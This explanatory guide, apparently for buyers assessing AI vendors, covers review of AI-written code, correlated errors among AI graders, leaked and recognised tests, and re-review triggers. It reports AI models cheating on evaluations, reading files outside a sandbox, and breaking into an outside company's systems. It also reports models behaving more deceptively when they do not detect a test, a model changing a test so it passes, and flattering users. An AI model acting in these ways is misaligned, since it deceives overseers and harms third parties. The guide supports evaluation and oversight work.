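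Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* is an advertisement announcing a commercial version of its reviewer. It reports that 16% of Anthropic's changes got substantive review comments before the company adopted the tool, and 54% did afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, but that figure measures only false alarms, not how many faults the tool missed.

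The announcement describes approval as "still a human call". But Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, that placed the company at a stage where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. Both descriptions may be accurate if a person clicks "approve" after the AI has read the code. The buyer should ask which description fits the vendor's current practice and record the date of the answer.

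*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human inspection with coding agents but acknowledges the problems. A human reviewer who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while a model may approve it. The paper's main remedy is to require several independent agents to agree. Someone can also hide instructions in the code that manipulate an AI reviewer, and there is no complete defence against this. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, so its independence needs to be considered separately.

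An earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025), concluded that AI suggestions were not reliable enough for full automation. Models have improved considerably since then, so the finding may no longer hold. The study also proposed that after the AI review, a person called the "Review Responsible" should decide whether another person must read the change, based on how critical or complex it is. At 2,000 changes a day, these decisions would take nearly 17 hours even at 30 seconds each, so a large vendor needs a written rule that settles most cases automatically.

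### The case for reading only some of it

If the vendor in the example spends nine minutes on every change, its reviewers can only skim. In the same 300 hours, they could spend half an hour on each of 600 changes, which is enough time to read 200 lines at the assumed speed. A payroll vendor could spend that time on tax calculations and bank transfers and leave the wording of help pages to an AI reviewer. This is a strong argument for risk-based review. He et al. likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read.

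But a vendor may also say "we take a risk-based approach" when nobody had time to review the work. To make the claim credible, the vendor should show that it sorts changes by what they could break, not by their length. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer who submitted it later said they would not have caught the problem on their own. The vendor should also prevent the author of a change, whether a person or an AI, from choosing the change's risk level.

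The rule still depends on somebody predicting where a fault would matter, and that prediction can be wrong. For example, a change to how a program formats dates can look harmless but make the payroll module read the wrong month. So people should also read a random sample of the changes that the rule lets through unread. If they read 60 and find no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. After 300 with no serious fault, that limit drops to about 1%. With 1,400 unread changes a day, even 1% would mean 14 seriously faulty changes a day, so the vendor has to keep sampling. Reading 15 a day would cover 300 in about a month. The vendor should also be able to show the buyer when it last changed the rule because of something found in the sample.

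### Tests, training data and safety analyses

A vendor that reviews "all production code" may not review anything outside the product itself, including tests that repeat the code's mistake, as in the overtime example. For at least the most important cases, a person should work out the expected results from the written requirements, without looking at the code.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest reviewing work by "contribution", a broader unit than the code change. A contribution can be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, however many AI agents worked on it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for the whole contribution. This suits model developers well, since a wrong conclusion from an experiment can do as much damage as a bug.

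Nobody can read millions of training examples, so a strong answer for AI-generated or AI-labelled data is that people review the AI's instructions, the filters that removed bad examples, and a random sample of what remained. How they review the sample matters, because people tend to anchor on the first plausible answer they see.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affect human annotation. In the study, 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community discussions by theme, producing over 7,000 annotations, and some of them saw labels suggested by an AI model. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and shifted the labels they chose towards the AI's. When the researchers used those labels as the answer key for grading the AI, its measured performance rose significantly.

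The workers who saw suggestions failed attention checks about as often as the others, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. But the task was subjective, and the workers were not experts. Anchoring may be weaker when people review code, where an overtime calculation, for example, is either right or wrong. It is probably a bigger problem when people judge whether a model's answer is harmful or whether a safety test went well enough.

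To keep the AI's judgement from influencing reviewers, the vendor can have them record their own first. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times by Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, lists useful information for buyers to request, including the reviewers' qualifications, whether they judged the raw responses independently, and how often they disagreed. If an AI wrote a safety analysis, one person should draw conclusions from the raw results before reading the AI's summary. If reviewers have agreed with the AI on all of the last thousand items, the buyer should ask to see the hardest ones.

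### Planting faults to measure review

All the records so far describe the review process. A seeded-defect test measures how well review works. The vendor plants known faults in work it sends for review and counts how many the reviewers catch.

Someone outside the reviewing team should write the test faults, modeling them on ones that have caused real incidents. The vendor should plant them in ordinary-looking changes over several weeks, with a separate block to keep them from reaching customers. It should then count how many faults the human reviewers catch, how many the AI reviewer catches, and how many the two catch together.

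Suppose reviewers find 35 of 50 planted faults, or 70%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 56% to 81%. If the vendor planted 200 faults and reviewers found 140, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. If a vendor's score falls from 40 to 35 out of 50 in a year, the drop may be due to chance rather than worse reviewing.

The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the reviewers missed. If the same reviewers found 140 real faults last quarter, and they catch real faults at the same 70% rate, there were about 200 and they missed 60. Replacing the 70% with the limits of the interval gives a range of about 30 to 110 missed faults.

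That estimate holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. A vendor that wants a good score can plant obvious mistakes, so the buyer should ask to see the list of planted faults after the test. Reviewers who know they are being tested will also read more carefully than usual. Whether 70% is good enough depends on later testing. If that testing catches nine in ten of the remaining faults, only 3% of all the faults reach customers, provided the tests don't tend to miss the same ones as the reviewers.

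Bodkin and colleagues describe a more demanding test for AI developers, proposed by Chan and colleagues. In this test, called oversight red-teaming, a company checks whether its oversight would catch an AI that had been ordered to sabotage experiments. An ordinary application vendor has little need for this. But a vendor that has never run a test of any kind could start by planting 20 faults, which would take little effort, and it would learn more from the results than from another page of policy.

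### Who understands the work, and who answers for it

A reviewer may catch a fault without understanding the work as a whole, but a vendor needs that understanding when something breaks. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it fails. Those people may use AI to find and display the work but not to answer the questions. If they can't explain the work, any release that depends on it stops until they can.

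The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If the responsible people would fail on a quarter of all contributions, nine random audits give at least a 90% chance of finding one such case. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 45 audits. The proposal has not been tried at a leading developer, and it acknowledges that its grading rules are immature. It is intended for the companies that train the most advanced models.

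A buyer can still borrow the idea by picking three changes at random from the vendor's log and asking the people who approved them to explain each one on a call. If approvers can explain only three-quarters of the changes they approve, then more than half the time a sample of three will include at least one they can't explain.

A vendor can easily respond to the last question, who answers for a missed fault, by naming a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a system they could not control. An engineer who has to give sixty approvals in a morning is in that position. So the vendor should name a manager who sets the reviewers' workload and can slow the work down, and the incident report should record what that manager changed afterwards.

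The buyer can also ask whether a person, an AI reviewer or nobody had read the changes that caused the vendor's last twenty serious faults. To interpret the answer, the buyer also needs to know what share of all changes people read. If people read 30% of changes, and those changes caused six of the twenty faults (also 30%), human review would appear to have made no difference. But it may still have helped if people were reading the riskiest changes, which would have caused more than 30% of the faults without human review.

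## Asking whether evaluation tools are independent of the model

The estimate that only 3% of faults reach customers holds only if the tests don't miss the same faults as the reviewers. When one AI model wrote the code, reviewed it and wrote the tests, the tests and the review probably miss the same faults.

### How shared errors add up

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is:

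p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the checkers always miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 10,000 faults, that is 550, compared with 100 if their misses were unrelated. The first checker would miss 1,000 by itself, so the second is still useful, but it catches only 45% of them rather than 90%.

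A vendor can measure the correlation by giving both checkers the same planted faults. If there are 200 faults and each checker misses 20, independent checkers should have about two misses in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation is about 0.5. A vendor that has run a seeded-defect test may already have these results if it recorded which checker caught which fault.

The correlation between the faults that two checks miss is unlikely to be zero, even for two human reviewers who have never met, because some faults are hard for anyone to see. The vendor should therefore compare the correlations for different pairs of checks. If an AI reviewer shares far more misses with the AI-written tests than with a human tester, the vendor needs more people or a different model.

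### What to ask

An evaluation tool can lack independence in several ways, and a vendor that has dealt with one may not have thought about the others. The dependence is technical when the model, or a closely related one, writes the tests, grades the answers or repairs the test code. It is informational when test material has leaked into the model's training, or when the model can recognise a test. It is organisational when the team that must ship the product also judges it, and financial when the developer selects and pays the outside evaluator.

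| Dependence | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which AI models wrote, repaired or graded the tests for this release? | "A separate agent checks the work." | A list of models by task, including anything the tested model did itself | The change log of the test code, with the author of each change |
| Technical | Which known faults did all your checkers miss? | "Three models have to agree." | The number of shared misses, and the number to expect from independent checkers | Seeded-defect results for each checker |
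| Informational | Could the model have seen these tests, or can it recognise them? | "We remove test data from training." | Scores on hidden tests next to scores on public ones | Both sets of scores, and a list of people who can read the hidden tests |
| Informational | How do you count a pass that the model got by cheating? | "Our model doesn't cheat." | The score with cheating as failure and as success, and how the vendor looked for it | Five runs that the vendor flagged as cheating |
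| Organisational | Who can declare that a release failed its tests? | "Quality is everyone's job." | A named person who does not answer for the release date | That person's last written objection, and what happened next |
| Financial | Who chose the outside evaluator, and who pays? | "Independent experts tested it." | The evaluator's name, what it received, and who may change its report | The contract clauses on payment and publication |

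An application vendor can answer all of these questions about its own tests. For the underlying model, it should refer the buyer to the developer's system card and say which questions the card does not cover.

### A model that helped to repair its own tests

The clearest public example of technical dependence is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Staff used the model "extensively" to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with harmful aims could influence the system meant to measure it. It also warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

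Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent aims of its own, and it had found no evidence of such aims. That lack of evidence is less reassuring because some of the search may have relied on test software that the model had helped to repair.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 itself, but the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also examined it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It had doubts about some of the supporting claims, and its findings gave it the impression that similar bad behaviours might remain undetected.

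For most buyers, an ordinary mistake is a more likely problem than a scheming model. Suppose a payroll test keeps crashing on payslips with overtime. A hurried engineer asks the model for a fix, and the model changes the test to skip those payslips. The score goes up because the hardest cases are gone. If the engineer accepts the change without reading it, they will report an improvement.

Anthropic is unlikely to be the only developer that does this. OpenAI staff used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to diagnose test results, and Pichai's remark that AI influences all of Google's code, taken literally, covers the code that tests Gemini. But developers differ in how much they disclose. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's. A buyer shouldn't mark Anthropic down for disclosing something that its rivals may not have disclosed. The AI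 policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic for the detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wants outside evaluators with real authority.

Anthropic has since given its models more of this work. According to the reference page *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model was a grader in tests of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview then reviewed a draft of the section on Claude Opus 4.7's alignment (how far the model behaves as its developer intends). According to allthings.how, the review pointed out that staff had worked under time pressure, that questions about models recognizing tests were still open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also has a section in which Claude reviews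 the alignment assessment. Such a review can find real weaknesses, but the reviewer comes from the same family as the model being assessed, so it may miss the same things.

### Graders that favour or resemble the model

Many vendors use one AI model to grade another's answers because there are too many for people to mark. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) is an early warning about this practice. It defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by other models or people, and distinguishes this from self-recognition, the ability to tell its own text apart. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, so removing the author's name from an answer may not remove the bias.

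Panickssery and colleagues also count a model as grading "itself" whenever the same underlying model produces the work and grades it, even with different instructions. "A separate agent checks the work" is therefore a weak answer, because the two agents may be the same model with different prompts.

However, a grader that prefers its own answers may be right if they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases where the grader's own answer was better from those where it was worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified, but some of it was for worse answers, and this was most common on tasks that the grader itself did badly.

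Shared mistakes are harder to deal with because they occur even when the grader and the model come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models may prefer those.

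*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models are, correcting for accuracy so that two good models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. More capable models were still more similar. Hard questions explained little of this trend, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to restore variety. The worrying implication is that, as models' faults get harder for people to find, vendors will rely more on AI graders just as those graders become more alike.

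The models in these studies are now old, but work from September 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which gives about 3.5 for these ten. Because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

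If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.21, they will both miss the same 2.9% of faults, compared with 1% if they were independent. Shared errors can also change a vendor's decisions. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, the panel's votes seemed to show that one system was significantly better than another, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for shared errors. A vendor that relies on such a panel could release an update that is no better than the old version.

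Changing the type of grader may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. Their errors were correlated, and paying for a vendor's higher tier did not change that. Language models that were warned about a known weakness of one decision model still repeated nearly all of its confident errors. The cause is unclear. The judges may share tendencies from training, but the human raters disagreed in some cases, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

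### The case for the strongest grader

A vendor could make a mistake by always choosing an unrelated grader, even a weaker one. A weak grader may be unable to follow a long legal argument, and a fluent wrong answer can fool it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that models that were better at a task also judged it more accurately.

If two checkers miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the fraction that gets past both is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). Suppose the vendor's first checker misses 10% of faults and the vendor needs a second. A strong model from the same family misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.4. A weaker model from another family misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. With the stronger model, 3.1% of faults would get past both checkers, and with the weaker one, 3.2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a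 strong grader can make up for a good deal of dependence.

The weakness of this argument is that the strongest model is least useful as a grader on questions it gets wrong itself. The same 2025 study found that stronger models made fewer such errors but were more biased towards their own answers when they did. Letting the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias. On balance, a vendor is right to give most of the grading to the strongest model available, as long as people check a sample. If another developer sells a model of about equal strength, the vendor should use that one.

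### Leaked tests

Test questions often appear online with their answers, and developers collect training text from the internet. Anthropic removes what it can of this material, but admits this is "not an exact science". Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a well-known school mathematics competition, and Anthropic was concerned that leaked answers had inflated the result.

Developers can also be wrong about what they trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that Anthropic had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic later corrected this to say it had also used questions from the public test set. The published scores were still usable because they came from a separate set of questions that Anthropic had not trained on. This is a good argument for hidden tests, which protect the result even when the developer's account of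 the training is wrong.

A model that can search the web may also find answers during the test. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check found 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. To learn how much this had affected the score, Anthropic had to remove the leaks and run those questions again. Five answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only slightly, from 82.62% to 82.07%.

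### Tests that the model recognises

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. According to the system card passages quoted in the second part of Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model could often tell the difference, even when it didn't say so. To check whether this affected the results, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common. According to allthings.how, doing the same with Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models.

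A good safety score may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test, and there is no settled way to measure how much. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz notes that one measure showed that model mentioning tests more often than recent models did, while another suggested the opposite. Anthropic was confident that the second result was wrong.

An application vendor can avoid much of this by building tests from real work. If a payroll vendor takes last month's payslips, removes the names and sends them through the normal system, the model has few clues that it is being tested. The vendor needs its customers' permission and still has to know the right answers.

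### Cheating, and how to count it

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol to measure its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its interim submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests.

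| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A buyer who reads a single impressive score should therefore ask how hard the vendor looked for cheating and how it counted any it found.

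METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably notice worse behaviour too. But it warned that a future model with no recorded misbehaviour might have learned to avoid detection. So the vendor that reports the least cheating isn't necessarily the better choice for a buyer.

Badly made training exercises can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some training exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related cheating then appeared in exercises outside the training set. Anthropic audited all exercises of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training.

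Cheating can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Test incidents at several developers that year reportedly involved the same outside testing contractor. If so, a buyer that uses models from two developers as a precaution may still be exposed to one contractor's mistakes. The buyer should ask both developers to name their testing contractors.

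### When the judges also have to ship

Anthropic's staff were under time pressure when they let Opus 4.6 work on its own test software, so a release date can make evaluation tools more dependent on the model. The obvious protection is to separate the people who judge a model from the people who need it released.

Anthropic partly does this. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, and a separate team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safety standard the model required. That is better than having one team do everything, but everyone involved works for Anthropic, which wants to sell the model.

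Independence matters more when tests can no longer settle what a model can do. Anthropic needed to know whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. The model had roughly reached the scores that would once have raised concern, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with powerful enough ones. These employees probably understand the work better than any outsider could, but they have an interest in the answer and the sample was small.

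Most application vendors have no specialist teams to separate. A twelve-person startup can still give the final say on test results to someone who isn't responsible for the release date, such as the head of customer support, who will have to deal with any faults. The buyer should ask to see that person's last written objection. If there has never been one, that person may not have the final say in practice.

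### Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house, but it acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models broke out of their limits. One partner saw Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which a test runs. The partner investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same weakness.

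A developer usually chooses its evaluators. If it also pays them, an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Refusing payment reduces this pressure but does not remove it. METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI. It also depends on developers' goodwill for access. METR admits it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this influence is a reason to trust METR more.

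An outside evaluator can also make mistakes because it relies on the developer's systems. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Anthropic's models, labelled some results "without thinking", meaning the model answered without reasoning first. But the model had been reasoning, because a default setting in Anthropic's API had changed. Anthropic disclosed the error and published corrected figures. A buyer that runs its own tests through an API could make the same mistake, so it should set every option explicitly.

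### Ways to reduce dependence, and their cost

Switching to a grader from another model family is the quickest change an application vendor can make. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest this will reduce shared errors, but the 2026 studies suggest many will remain. The vendor has to pay for a second model, rewrite its grading instructions and send customers' data to another company, which some customers' contracts may not allow.

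Hidden tests protect against leaks, but they take more work to maintain because somebody has to write them, control who reads them and replace them as they age. Running them through a developer's API also sends the questions to the developer's servers, so they don't stay completely secret. A buyer can't judge the quality of a test it isn't allowed to see, but the vendor can show it retired questions instead. As a related precaution, Anthropic's alignment tests don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with its training, with marked exceptions.

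Fixed test code means the vendor freezes the tests before it has the new model, and the new model may not change them. If a test breaks, a person has to repair it, which can delay a release by days. A vendor that can't accept the delay could let an AI make the repair and then run an older model on the repaired test. If the older model scored 80% last month and scores 90% now, the repair probably made the test easier. This check takes little work and catches large changes, but it won't reveal a repair that helps only the new model.

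Human-graded samples take staff time, but they measure the problem directly. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. The vendor should also use those examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes, before applying the method to new data. The best method depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a few do.

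Suppose an AI grader passes 9,500 of 10,000 answers. People then grade a random 200 of the passes and find that 10 (5%) are wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 9%, so between 260 and 850 of the passes are probably wrong. The people should grade the answers before they see the AI's verdict.

A small vendor that can afford only one of these measures should probably start with the human-graded sample. Grading 200 answers at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. The result will show whether the other measures are worth paying for.

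## Asking what triggers a renewed review

A sample of human-graded answers describes only the version of the product that gave them. If the vendor changes the model a week later, someone has to decide whether the change is large enough to justify repeating the grading. A careful vendor lists in advance the conditions under which it will test again, and the buyer needs its own list.

A vendor uses triggers to determine when to repeat its own evaluations, while a buyer uses them to determine when to review the vendor again, either by repeating some of the questions or by rerunning the buyer's own test of the product. A vendor that changes its product several times a day can run automated tests each time, but a buyer can't review the vendor that often. In April 2026, for example, Claude's fixes to Anthropic's API averaged about 27 a day. The buyer therefore needs fewer, broader triggers than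 the vendor.

The buyer also needs a trigger that the vendor can't have, based on changes in how the buyer uses the product. If a personnel department starts using a meeting-notes assistant to summarise disciplinary hearings, the buyer's old assessment no longer fits, even though nothing has changed at the vendor.

### What each trigger catches

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
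| A new model | The largest changes in ability and behaviour | Every change made between one model and the next |
| Further training of an old model | Shifts in tone or accuracy under an unchanged name | Faults in the software and servers around the model |
| A changed system prompt, tool or safety filter | Changes that alter the answers but not the model | Changes to servers and settings that nobody thinks of as product changes |
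| More AI autonomy in development | Old answers about human review that no longer hold | A gradual shift that never crosses the line |
| An incident | Faults that no test anticipated | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| A changed safety framework | Commitments that the developer has weakened | Changes in practice under an unchanged policy |
| A set time, such as six months | Slow drift, and changes that nobody announced | Harm that starts and ends between two reviews |

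(A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a vendor sends to the model along with each request.)

Buyers are least likely to have a trigger for changes in AI autonomy. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose so fast between February and August 2026 that an answer about human review given in February would have been badly outdated by August. A change in permissions is a better trigger than a percentage, which depends on how the vendor counts. When an AI is first allowed to merge code or edit test software without a person's approval, someone has to change a setting, and that change has a date.

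A time limit is crude, but it's the only trigger in the table that works even if nobody notices or announces anything, so every buyer with a high-stakes use should have one.

It makes sense to match the review to what triggered it: an automated test after a changed prompt, a few questions after a new model, and the full set of questions after a serious incident. If every small change triggers a full review, the people responsible will soon approve changes without reading them, much as overloaded code reviewers do.

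### What to ask

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes make you repeat your evaluations? | "We test continuously." | A list that matches each kind of change to the tests it requires, including changes to prompts, filters and servers | Test results for the last three changes of different kinds |
| What can change without a new version name? | "We're always improving the product." | A yes or no for each part of the product, and a log of changes that customers can read | Six months of that log |
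| What change in AI's role in your development would make you recheck your controls? | "AI makes our process safer." | A named permission, such as merging without human approval | The review that followed the last such change |
| What happens when scores are good but people report that something is wrong? | "We value feedback." | A named person who can reverse an update because of such reports | The last reversal, with the dates of the first complaint and the fix |
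| How long can we keep the current version, and can we test the next one first? | "You'll always have the latest model." | A retirement date, and a period in which both versions run | Retirement notices for the last two versions |
| What has changed since you last answered these questions? | "Nothing material." | A dated list, including any change to the safety framework | The old and new frameworks, with the differences marked |

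The question about keeping the current version draws on the National Law Review article on due diligence, which also recommends asking for assurances that a new version will still do what the customer bought the old one to do. An application vendor should be able to explain what it retests when the developer changes the underlying model.

### What existing rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed public list of triggers. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. This part of the code applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act.

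Before it sells such a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that justifies its view that the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Measure 7.6 then requires an update whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The examples include:

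- one of the listed conditions has come true
- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer have changed what the model can do or tends to do
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better test methods have appeared

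If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish that update and a full risk assessment before it offers the changed model to customers. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses and justifies, such as after a given amount of training or when a wider group of users gets access.

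The Code of Practice also covers AI-generated development work, at least in outline. The Model Report must describe how the developer uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it intends to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. Signatories must reassess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a material change in how they develop models that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable.

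Customers benefit little from this directly, since the reports go to the AI Office and concern severe, large-scale harm. But a buyer can borrow the idea and ask a vendor to list in advance what would undermine a safety claim. A payroll vendor could write, for example, "We consider this tool reliable as long as the model is the one we tested, a person checks every change to the tax rules, and fewer than one customer in a thousand reports a wrong payslip in a month."

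Developers' own frameworks have similar limits. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models and to changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, if those changes are significant enough that the earlier safety reports no longer apply. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which could mean a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or when six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had built up. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around periodic risk reports. These triggers concern catastrophic risks, not ordinary accuracy.

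A 2011 letter from regulators, known as SR 11-7, used to guide US banks on "model risk", the harm that can follow from wrong or misused model outputs. As the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) sets out, banks were to review each model at least annually, validate purchased models in the same way as their own, and check any use of a model beyond its original scope.

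The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter on April 17, 2026, and dropped its annual minimum. The timing of validation now depends on, among other things, how often and how much the model changes. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", though banks should still decide on suitable controls for it. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The exclusion may matter less than it seems, because SR 11-7 defined a model by its quantitative output, so it was never clear that the letter covered systems that write text.

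*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion and announces a plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites unnamed sources who said in June that examiners were asking banks about their AI vendors, their vendors' subcontractors and their plans for failures.

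On November 4, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds the case of a vendor that changes its underlying model while the bank's contract stays the same. Neither point creates a new requirement. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC disclosed it had prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI" ("super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI), so a bank could also fairly ask its regulator about human review of the framework.

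### Three cases in which the vendor's checks failed

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery, and the company decided to go ahead.

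Further training is an obvious trigger, and it worked as intended here, since OpenAI tested the update before launch. But the tests measured the wrong things. A rule that testers' doubts lead to more testing, even when the scores are good, could have stopped the update. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a launch. A customer's own triggers would have been of little use, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it, and a monthly test would probably have missed a fault that lasted a few days.

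Anthropic's case of the same year involved no change to a model at all. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to the balancing of traffic on August 29 made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
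- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
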